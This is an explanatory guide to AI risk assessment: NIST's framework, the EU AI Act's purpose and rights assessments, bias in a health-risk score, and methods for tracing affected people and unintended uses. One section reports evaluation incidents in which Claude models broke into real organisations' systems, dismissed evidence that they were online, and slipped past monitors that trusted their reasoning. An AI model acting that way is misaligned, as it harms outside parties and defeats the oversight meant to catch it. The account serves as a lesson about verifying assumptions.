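In the playbook, NIST also asks organisations to state which conditions and purposes count as "off-label" for their system. The term comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a condition that the regulator has not approved it to treat, often for good reasons. Off-label uses of software can be sensible too. NIST recommends reviewing them, especially in high-risk settings, and documenting the decision and the trade-offs. The clinic might forbid the use of its software on children's notes, or test it on them and extend the stated purpose. It can identify this use as off-label only because it recorded that the software is for patients "aged 18 or over". A purpose as broad as "improve patient care" would cover every use in the clinic.

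After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST advises setting a maximum level of risk in advance and not deploying a system that exceeds it. NIST also says an organisation may consider "no-go" when mapping the risk is "prohibitively difficult". This matters because companies are often tempted to treat an unknown risk as a small one.

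But the advice is weak. NIST does not define "prohibitively difficult", and an organisation that reaches that point need only consider stopping. NIST also says that these decisions should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interest, which is hard for a company whose income depends on the launch. An organisation could make the advice firmer by listing, before it begins, the facts it needs in order to proceed. For the clinic, one such fact might be who checks a summary before a doctor acts on it. If neither the supplier nor the practice manager can say who does this, the clinic would not buy the software.

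An organization can also narrow a system's use until it is possible to map. NIST contrasts an open-ended public chatbot, whose tasks and settings keep changing, with a chatbot that gives template replies along a fixed path. The second is much easier to map, measure and manage, but much less useful to many customers. Open-ended chatbots are now among the most widely used AI products, and few of their developers will give up that breadth to make documentation easier. In practice, whoever deploys the chatbot for a particular job often has to do the mapping.

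### Other starting points

NIST states on its website that it is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. An organisation that uses the five categories should record which version it followed and check for a newer one before it starts another map.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment for an AI system and how to document it. It concentrates on how the system's intended and foreseeable applications could affect individuals, groups and society. NIST's map includes these effects alongside the organisation's business case and risk tolerance. This difference in emphasis can change what an assessor notices. A clinic might rate a three-day software failure as a minor problem for itself, because its doctors can go back to reading the full notes, but a patient whose appointment it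 cancels in the meantime could be diagnosed late.

In NIST's newer draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an organisation first sets its objectives and then builds its own assessment from a set of "events" and "tools", which produce data on what it wants to measure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft came out on 7 August and was open for comments until 6 October.

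Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as articulate and organise; define and construct; apply and measure; and synthesise and interrogate. In the clinic, a map entry might state that doctors check each summary against the notes. An assessor following the newer draft might instead test whether doctors notice when a summary omits a medicine. To do this, the assessor would remove medicines from some practice summaries and count how many omissions the doctors catch.

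Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, welcomes the lack of a standard test. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure when people target it. Before relying on a result, he would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions affected them and what it left untested.

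Starting from objectives also has a weakness, because the organisation chooses them. A clinic that has never thought about patients who speak little English will not set out to learn how the software treats them. NIST intends the tests to show whether a system keeps negative impacts low, but somebody first has to know whom the system could affect. The two documents therefore work better together, with the map supplying the objectives and the tests showing whether the map's entries are true.

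### How the wording of a purpose matters in law

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a vague statement of purpose has few consequences for the writer. The consequences could be much greater under the EU's AI Act. The Act places extra duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and a system's intended purpose plays a large part in whether it counts as one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples that include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants' credit. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities, so they have a reason to describe a product in whatever way keeps it out of the high-risk class.

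In paragraphs 10 to 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission asks providers to leave no ambiguity about a system's scope, because the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, comes from the provider's own materials. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system counts as high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable from what the system can do.

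A disclaimer alone does not exclude a use from a system's intended purpose if the provider's other materials promote that use. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant as "AI for every task in your business". Its website shows a manager using the assistant to rank job applicants, while a clause deep in the terms of service forbids its use in hiring. Under the draft, ranking applicants is part of the product's intended purpose, so the company would have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. To avoid this, it would have to remove the example and describe the product's limits clearly and consistently in all its materials.

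Suppose the company does so and sells the assistant only for drafting letters, but a customer turns it into a tool for sorting CVs. The customer has changed the purpose, and the European Commission warns that the customer may take on a provider's obligations. The software is the same in both cases, but who carries the duties depends on what the company told people it was for.

The European Commission's page presents these guidelines as a draft, published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. After a postponement in 2026, the Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as CV sorting, and from 2 August 2028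 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law.

The draft gives providers a good reason to be specific, which should produce more useful records, but it will also encourage some of them to write mainly to satisfy the regulator. A provider of a general-purpose assistant could attach the same list of excluded uses to every document and meet the demand for consistency without finding out what its customers do. The draft partly guards against this by taking into account how the provider presents the product as a whole. But an assessor should still treat a purpose written to avoid a legal duty as evidence of what the provider wants to be responsible for, and as much weaker evidence of how people use the system.

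### When the recorded setting is false

An entry can be specific and still be wrong, and people will rely on it more if it is more useful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found such an error in its own safety testing. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve secret information. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, the test machines were connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

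The false entry arose from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests. Neither noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

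Several decisions had relied on that one entry. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do without the safeguards it adds to its public products, so it left those safeguards off, which it acknowledges is safe only when the test is properly contained. The instructions did not limit where a model could search, and nobody watched the logs as the tests ran. These choices are easier to defend if the machines really are offline, but together they meant that nothing else was in place to stop the models when the entry turned out to be false.

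The models had been given the same false description, and in July Anthropic largely attributed their behaviour to it, judging the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It changed its view in September after closer study, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers re-ran parts of the transcript with increasingly strong signs that the setting was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

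The description could also have misled the people checking the models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor treated those statements as true. Such a monitor adds little protection against a false record if its only information about the setting comes from a source that relies on that record.

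An accurate description would not have solved every problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions there. Still, Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, and checking a connection is far easier than correcting a model's judgement.

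NIST's playbook, which NIST offers as guidance, includes a list of network connections, but here both companies could have written "none" in good faith. NIST also recommends a process for testing whether assumptions about the setting remain accurate, which would have been more useful. Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented the incidents, including checking every possible route to the internet before the tests began. A risk map can prompt such checks if each important entry records who verified it, how and when. For example, readers of the entry "No internet access, according to the supplier" can see that nobody has tried the connection. If the entry is instead "No internet access; our engineer tried to reach outside addresses from each machine on 3 March", they can see what somebody did and that the result may be out of date by June.

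The same applies to the people in a setting. If the clinic's map shows that a pharmacist checks every dose, the assessor can ask for the log of corrections and compare it with the staff rota. Two weeks without corrections may mean that the software made no mistakes, or that the pharmacist was away and did not check the doses.

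## Identifying the people affected

The clinic's map so far lists six doctors as the users of its note-summarising software. The software affects far more people, most of whom will never open it. An assessor has to identify everyone a system's use can help or harm, including people who don't operate it.

People belong on the longer list for different reasons. The doctors operate the system and may lose the habit of reading full notes. They apply its output to the patients. Other people supply its data, such as former patients whose records the supplier used for training, or a patient's sister whose inherited illness appears in his notes. With image generators, the data may be a person's likeness. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restricts systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those people may never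 have heard of the app. Bystanders have no connection with the system, such as a cyclist hit by a driver who was drowsy from the wrong medicine. Finally, some harm to groups is visible only when many cases are compared. For example, the summaries might be slightly worse for patients who speak little English, but no single patient could tell this from bad luck.

### Tracing effects outward

NIST advises organisations to record the affected individuals, groups and communities. One way to find them is to start from a single output, such as one summary, and work outward:

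1. Ask who acts on the output and what they do differently because of it.
2. Ask who gains or loses from that action. If it hands out something scarce, such as appointments or loans, include the people who miss out.
3. Go back to the inputs and ask whose records, words, voices or pictures they contain.
4. Look for people who share a home, workplace or road with anyone already listed.
5. Imagine a year of outputs and ask whether the errors would collect in one group.

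Suppose a summary leaves out that a patient needs an interpreter. The doctor doesn't book one, so the patient's 14-year-old daughter misses school to translate, and she misunderstands the dose. There is little point in the assessor tracing the effects further, to the daughter's exam results or her teacher's workload, because the clinic would still fix the problem the same way, by copying the interpreter request straight from the patient's record.

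An assessor can stop tracing a chain of effects when going further would not change the design, the checks or the decision to use the system. A remote effect that could kill someone should stay on the list even if it looks unlikely, because its severity may change the decision later.

Researchers often keep interviewing people until several in a row reveal nothing new. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, stopping after 12 interviews with people who evaluate language-model products. They warn that few of the people they approached replied, which probably skewed the group. Interviews with similar people can stop revealing anything new even when people outside the group would have more to add.

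### A health score that predicted cost

The people who miss out are easy to overlook, and an American health-risk score shows how much this can matter. Hospitals and insurers used the score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assessed about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

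The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. On average, Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score.

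The cause was the label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The hospital wanted to know who would need care, but the developer had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Although sicker people generally cost more, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, transport, distrust and discrimination as possible reasons, and note that researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the developer had left race out of the inputs.

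Several reasonable checks would have missed the bias. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than White patients, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, and made up 19.2% of those enrolled but only 11.9% of the sample. The cost predictions were also about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias showed up only in a comparison of Black and White patients' health at equal scores.

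They then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The people this would have helped were below the original cut-off and had no reason to know that a score existed, and a survey of enrolled patients would have missed all of them.

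The doctors' review corrected very little. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the rates it actually used, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black, compared with the actual 19.2%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The map entry "a doctor reviews the score" would have been true but would have suggested far more protection than patients were getting.

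The researchers also trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were Black was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was less effective at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total cost.

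When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer together tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Regulators reacted within a day of publication. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that two state departments wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, asking it to prove the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. One product was fixed, but Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions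 of "health needs". He added that poorer, rural and less-educated patients face the same problem, because they also get less care than they need.

### Splitting results by group

An assessor who splits results by group needs to compare them with something other than the quantity the model predicts. An assessor could detect the bias in the health score by comparing it with blood pressure and diagnoses, but not with spending, which the score predicted. Comparing a hiring tool's results with managers' past choices would repeat any prejudice in those choices. Later job performance might be a better measure, provided the same prejudice doesn't affect how managers rate it.

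The assessor should choose the groups before seeing the results, using the tracing exercise to decide which ones matter. If an assessor makes 20 independent comparisons between groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. People who belong to more than one group matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their categories prevented them from studying patients with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

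Error rates are harder to measure for small groups. In the clinic's trial on 200 records, three summaries (1.5%) left out a current medicine. If 20 of those records belong to patients who speak little English and all three omissions are among them, the rate for that group is 15%. This would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. But even if the true rate for these patients were one in seven, a sample of 20 would contain no omissions about one time in twenty. So if the clinic finds none among the 20, it would still have to test more records, or pool results with other clinics, before telling these patients that the software works as well for them.

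Splitting results also requires data about who belongs to which group, and European law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus on AI lets providers and deployers process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards, and show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Deployers do not have to do this, so one that does not want to find bias can legally avoid checking for it.

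Ready-made tests are often a poor substitute for local data. All 12 practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had decided against using public tests for demeaning or stereotyped output because the tests did not fit their products closely enough. One had needed tests for workplace situations, which differ from casual chat. Some also gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to fix. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but it can leave a serious harm out of the assessment. The study explains why people reject such tests, but its sample is too small to show how common this is.

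### Asking the people affected

An assessor needs both statistics and accounts from people who live with a system's effects. Those people can often suggest where to look, and statistics can measure a gap once someone suspects it. A patient who put off seeing a specialist because she couldn't get time off work could have told the score's developer that low spending doesn't mean good health, but she could not have discovered the racial gap from her own experience.

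In the Thai eye clinics described earlier, the team changed the referral procedure based on interviews and observation. But the team interviewed nurses who operated the system, while the burden fell on patients. Interviewers who rely on staff will hear only about the problems that staff notice.

Panels let people respond to one another. In a Delphi panel, members do this anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after reading other people's reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi panel of 272 AI experts. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These findings help in deciding who should act, but they are much less useful to a clinic, because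 "the general public" doesn't identify which patients a summary might hurt, and the panel consisted of experts.

Community review brings a proposed system to the people it would affect before anyone installs it. Advocates can speak for people who are too ill, busy or frightened to attend. Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) reports that the NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, wants healthcare AI to be audited for fairness and communities to have a veto over it. A veto would give a community more influence than a comment form, but whether it led to better assessments would depend on who held it and what test results they could see.

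A common objection is that consultation is token. An organisation can invite patients to a meeting after signing the contract, thank them and change nothing. The assessor can check for this by recording the harms, ratings and open decisions before and after each meeting and comparing the two records. If nothing has changed after several meetings, either the first assessment was unusually good or the organisation was not listening. NIST's playbook similarly suggests recording what people said and how the organisation used it.

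The people consulted may also not represent everyone affected. A patient panel that meets on Tuesday afternoons will probably include more retired people than parents of young children, and an advocate for one group may know little about another. Paying people for their time and meeting in the evening would help, but a panel of ten still cannot include everyone. The assessor can compare the panel with the traced list of affected people, interview people from the missing groups, and check claims about frequency against data. One person's account is enough reason to list a possible harm, but not to establish how often it happens.

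The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no complete list of affected people to compare a panel with, and it cannot consult everyone a customer's future product might affect. It can still consult groups who face similar problems across many products, such as children or speakers of languages the model handles badly, and tell customers whom it left out. The clinic has a much easier task because it knows who its patients are.

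### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

*Article 27* of the European Union's AI Act will require some deployers to identify the people their systems affect. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, and to companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The requirement does not apply to a private manufacturer that sorts job applications with AI, even though its system may be high-risk.

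Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that setting
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, and update any information it considers out of date.

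Deployers can complete all this without speaking to anyone affected. The Act says they "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but only in a recital, which explains the law without adding a duty (European Union, 2024).

Deployers can also reuse parts of the data-protection assessment that EU law requires for some uses of personal data when they assess effects on fundamental rights. This saves work, but the two assessments can concern different people. If a bank wrongly refuses a woman a mortgage, her children lose a home too, although the bank may hold no data about them. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments but places its step for seeking people's opinions in the data-protection part, under "Opinion of data subjects", which may leave out people such as these children.

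*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers that is consistent with the Act but is not official guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate each right separately on a four-level scale and do not average across rights, so a small gain in one right cannot hide a serious loss in another. It makes sense to rate groups of patients separately for the same reason.

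It is too early to know whether Article 27 will change anyone's decisions, because the duty applies only from 2 December 2027. *AI Omnibus*, from the civil-society group ECNL, criticises the delay from August 2026 and warns that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026, open for comment until 15 January 2027, and invited deployers to try it on their own systems. These trials could provide early evidence if deployers report which risks they had previously missed and what they changed as a result.

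### Harms spread thinly over a society

Article 27 refers to groups as well as individuals. *Groups of persons in the proposed AI Act amendments* describes this as a major novelty compared with data protection law, which concentrates on the individual. Including groups helps in cases like the health score, where an assessor can name the group and count its losses, but helps much less when the harm is to something people share.

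Suppose a town council invites letters about planning applications. It used to receive 40 per application, and its two planning officers read them all. Then residents start using an AI assistant that writes a persuasive objection in a minute, and the council receives 2,000. Each resident saves time, but the officers can no longer read everything, and they miss the one letter explaining that the site floods every winter. If an assessor interviewed the assistant's users, they would report a benefit. If the assessor traced the effects of a single letter, they would find no problem, because one extra letter does no harm by itself.

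Harms to institutions can be among the most serious. In Saeri and colleagues' business-as-usual scenario, experts rated false information and the concentration of power among the five most severe risks. Both can harm particular people, but much of the damage is to elections, public debate and other institutions. A method that requires a named victim for every entry will tend to omit this damage.

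An assessor can include harms to an institution by listing the institution as an affected party and choosing a way to measure the harm. For the planning assistant, the entry could be "the council's ability to read objections", measured by the number of letters per application and the share that officers read. The assessor should also ask what would happen if every competitor sold the same product, because a company with 5% of the market accounts for about 100 of the 2,000 letters and could truthfully report that withdrawing its product would barely help.

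Even a good measure may not detect an effect in one deployment if the effect on each person is small. The persuasion experiment described earlier was too small to distinguish a one-point shift in support from no effect. A simple comparison between two groups would need about 40,000 people in each to detect that shift reliably. Few deployers have that many users, and those that do may have little reason to look for such an effect. A regulator or a large provider would have to combine results from many deployments, which it can do only if the deployers have measured the same thing.

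## Finding unintended uses

Once an assessor knows what a system is for and whom it affects, they can work out what else people will do with it. Most of these people will mean no harm. A doctor who has come to trust the clinic's note-summarising software might ask it whether two drugs are safe together, a question it wasn't designed to answer. The practice manager might start using the summaries to decide who gets a longer appointment. Doctors might also write shorter notes because the software will tidy them up, until the notes no longer contain what a good summary needs. Deliberate attackers call for other methods, because they choose their actions to get around whatever the assessor has planned for.

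Uses like these account for a large share of reported problems. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that 30.9% of the cases it analysed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, involved irresponsible or unintended use, or overreliance on the software. About half of those cases also involved an unreliable model. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 700 incidents for the AI-testing company Giskard, attributed only 15% of the language-model failures it analysed to intentional abuse. Both figures depend on what people notice and report, so they are unlikely to include less newsworthy effects, such as a doctor writing shorter notes.

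### Why these uses are hard to foresee

In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why purposeful actions so often have unanticipated results. One of his answers was ignorance, and another was error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A supplier whose last three products were used only by doctors will tend to assume that the fourth will be too. People may also want the intended result too much to consider any others, or hold values that seem to require the action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. If the clinic's supplier warns doctors not to ask the software about drug interactions, some of them will learn from the warning that it answers such questions.

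More information helps with ignorance, but it does little to help a team that has stopped looking because the launch is in two weeks. Merton also pointed out that unanticipated results aren't always bad. The same is true of unintended uses, so an assessor should list them before deciding which to prevent.

Timing adds a difficulty that David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, called the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what needs changing. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. This can apply even to software that a supplier can update overnight. If the doctors have written short notes for a year, restoring the old version won't bring back the missing details. The dilemma is a reason to keep changes easy as well as to predict better, for example by signing a short contract and having doctors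 write full notes during the first months.

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) discusses Collingridge's dilemma but puts much of the blame for unforeseen harms on developers' "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It reviews 35 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had begun asking authors to describe the possible harms of their research. Authors often assumed that only users could have bad intentions, or that "harm" meant war or mass disaster. One was certain that a method's failure would have no negative consequences for society. The review describes these themes but doesn't count how often each one appeared.

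Developers first built general sentiment classifiers, which sort text by the feeling it expresses, to assess product reviews. Other people later used them to predict suicidal intent. A developer who considered only product reviews would have had no reason to ask what harm could follow if the classifier missed a warning sign.

Even with more imagination, assessors would miss some uses, because modern AI products combine parts from several companies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's service classifies the result as a mental-health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report, though she may only have had a bad afternoon. Each supplier could test its own part without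 discovering that the chatbot had become a way to report tired staff to their employer.

### Questions that vary the use

The simplest method is to take the purpose from the risk map and change one part at a time. In the clinic's entry, six doctors use the software to summarise adult patients' notes before appointments. The assessor can ask who else could open the software, whose notes they might enter, what else they could do with a summary, and what happens if nobody opens the original notes.

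For each answer, the assessor then asks what the person would gain. A receptionist who handles 30 requests a day for sick notes has a good reason to copy summaries into the notes, so that use goes on the list. The assessor leaves out summarising blank records because nobody gains anything by it. Without this second question, the list would include every possible combination of people and tasks, most of which will never happen.

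Teams can trace the consequences of a use with a Futures Wheel. They write the use in the middle of a board, assume it has become common and ask what happens next. They add a consequence to the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible, then repeat the question for two more rings. For example, if receptionists copy summaries into sick notes, employers will see medical details they have no right to. Some patients will then stop telling their doctors about their drinking, and the doctors will prescribe drugs that are dangerous with alcohol.

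An Empathy Map starts from a person instead. The team writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) asked teams to choose one person they could relate to and one they could not. Both structured methods clearly outperformed a blank board, but this comparison rests on only two workshops per method.

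Some structure is useful because people who list uses unaided tend to focus on alarming ones. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), people who listed uses without a tool named mostly high-risk ones and barely mentioned risks from how people interact with AI. Over-reliance and gradual adaptation are risks of this kind.

### Working back from a failure

Another method asks the team to assume that something has already gone wrong:

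1. Tell everyone that a year has passed, the software has worked exactly as specified, and a patient has come to serious harm.
2. Give each person ten minutes to write down, alone, how it happened.
3. Read the accounts aloud. For each one, ask what the last person did, why it seemed sensible and what made it possible.
4. Keep working back until you reach something the clinic could have noticed or prevented, and record the use that led to the harm.

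The condition that the software worked as specified rules out the easiest answer, a technical fault. In *Farsight* (2024), which tested tools for predicting the harms of AI features, most participants at first thought about technical faults and limitations rather than about who would use the feature. People write alone because, as Govers and colleagues note, open discussion makes them wait their turn and hold back ideas that others might judge.

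Suppose someone at the clinic writes that a patient's cancer went undiagnosed because nobody booked her follow-up. Working back, the team finds that the summary left out the line "see again in six weeks", and that the receptionist had been booking follow-ups from the summaries because they open in one click and the full notes take four. The clinic could detect this unintended use within a week by checking which screen receptionists have open.

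A vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is. The clinic should treat this one as a reason to check how receptionists book follow-ups, without assuming they do it this way.

### Past incidents and field trials

An assessor can also learn from past incidents elsewhere. For each one, the assessor writes down which conditions also hold for the new product, which differ, and what would have to change for the same thing to happen again. The most instructive incidents are hard to find because they may come from another industry.

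*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for finding unintended uses by comparing a product with 2,034 past incidents. The comparison uses the similarity of their descriptions and eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool returned a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A search based only on similar wording returned a dispute over the training data for an image generator.

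The language model GPT-4o preferred the tool's choice in 86.2% of 246 such comparisons. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the tool, so the score partly reflects the tool's training to match GPT-4o's judgments. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, which is reassuring, although the rater was one of the researchers. Twenty-one people who tried the tool rated their own risk plans more highly afterwards. The study had no control group, so another hour of work without the tool might have improved the plans just as much.

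A field trial, in which a limited number of people use the system for their real work, may reveal uses that don't appear in reports of past incidents. The assessor should let participants choose their own tasks, because people who follow assigned tasks will mostly use the system as its designers intended. If participants agree, the assessor can review what they did and ask them each week about any uses they hadn't planned. In the Thai eye clinics described earlier, this kind of observation exposed problems that testing the software had not.

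Small trials miss rare uses, just as they miss errors that affect small groups. If one person in 100 would use a product in a certain way, a trial needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Trials can also be too short, since doctors are unlikely to change how they write notes in the first fortnight. Because a trial involves real patients, the clinic should keep its existing checks until the trial ends.

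### Language models as a source of ideas

Researchers have tested for several years whether language models can suggest what a team would otherwise miss. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used a table with affected people as rows and types of AI error as columns. Each cell became a short scenario, such as "imagine you are an applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected". Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 then described the harm that might follow.

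Across five settings, including hiring, loans and medical diagnosis, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 came up with 4,113 possible harms. Their combined list was more varied than either list alone. In interviews, nine responsible-AI professionals found harms they thought they would have missed, but warned that the tool could replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

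In the pilot tests, when a scenario did not specify what an organisation would do with the system's output, both the crowd workers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses instead of harmful consequences. Buçinca and colleagues wanted consequences, so they specified the use. An assessor looking for unintended uses should leave the use unspecified.

*Farsight* reports a study of 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts for language models. Each participant first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a toxic text detector with the help of the Farsight tool, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The written guide made almost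 no difference.

Seven raters found no significant change in how likely or severe the harms were, but they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The participants found imagining uses the hardest part of the exercise. Many were surprised when the software suggested that a personnel department might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants.

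Both studies used models much weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence of how good the suggestions would be now. In *Privy* (2025), a later test of a tool for assessing privacy risks, the generated uses prompted one participant to think of a new one, in which someone hides a post from a group but forgets that other people could pass it on. But participants complained about the effort of working through 7 to 12 suggestions and worried that the tool would bias their thinking.

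Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI help more directly, in ten workshops with 54 people. Six workshops assessed a companion chatbot and four assessed a system for allocating donor kidneys. For each product, half the teams had an AI assistant that could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find related incidents. For the chatbot, the AI-assisted teams listed 96 risks and the others listed 80. Raters judged the assisted teams' risks slightly more plausible and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the assisted teams listed 46 risks and the others listed 42, with no significant difference in plausibility or severity.

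The researchers also noticed that people tended to suggest slower, society-wide harms, while the AI mostly suggested things the model might do wrong. Most teams preferred to think for themselves first and turn to the AI when they got stuck. That seems the right order, especially as one participant said that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short. More worryingly, members of the assisted chatbot teams became less anxious about the product and more willing to recommend it, although nobody had made it safer.

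*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a method that aims to find less obvious risks. A language model plays a set of affected people, each of whom names others to include. These simulated people then discuss the risks, and the system prioritizes concerns from those who connect otherwise separate groups. The risks it identified for a companion chatbot scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and scored no lower for plausibility or severity.

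In a second test, 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries worked in 11 teams. Some teams started from the system's list and others from risks that 45 AI practitioners had suggested. The teams that started from the system's list identified more risks, including more that concerned society as a whole or people's relationship with the chatbot. Starting from a more unusual list seems to help people think of a wider range of risks. Neither this study nor the one by Govers and colleagues compared the suggestions with what users of a real product later did, which would be a much better test of foresight.

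### People who think the exercise doesn't apply to them

These tools do little for people who see no reason to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation with templates, training and an active review team for responsible AI (RAI). Data scientists there largely ignored the assessment forms, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so those whose products involved neither felt no need to consider it further.

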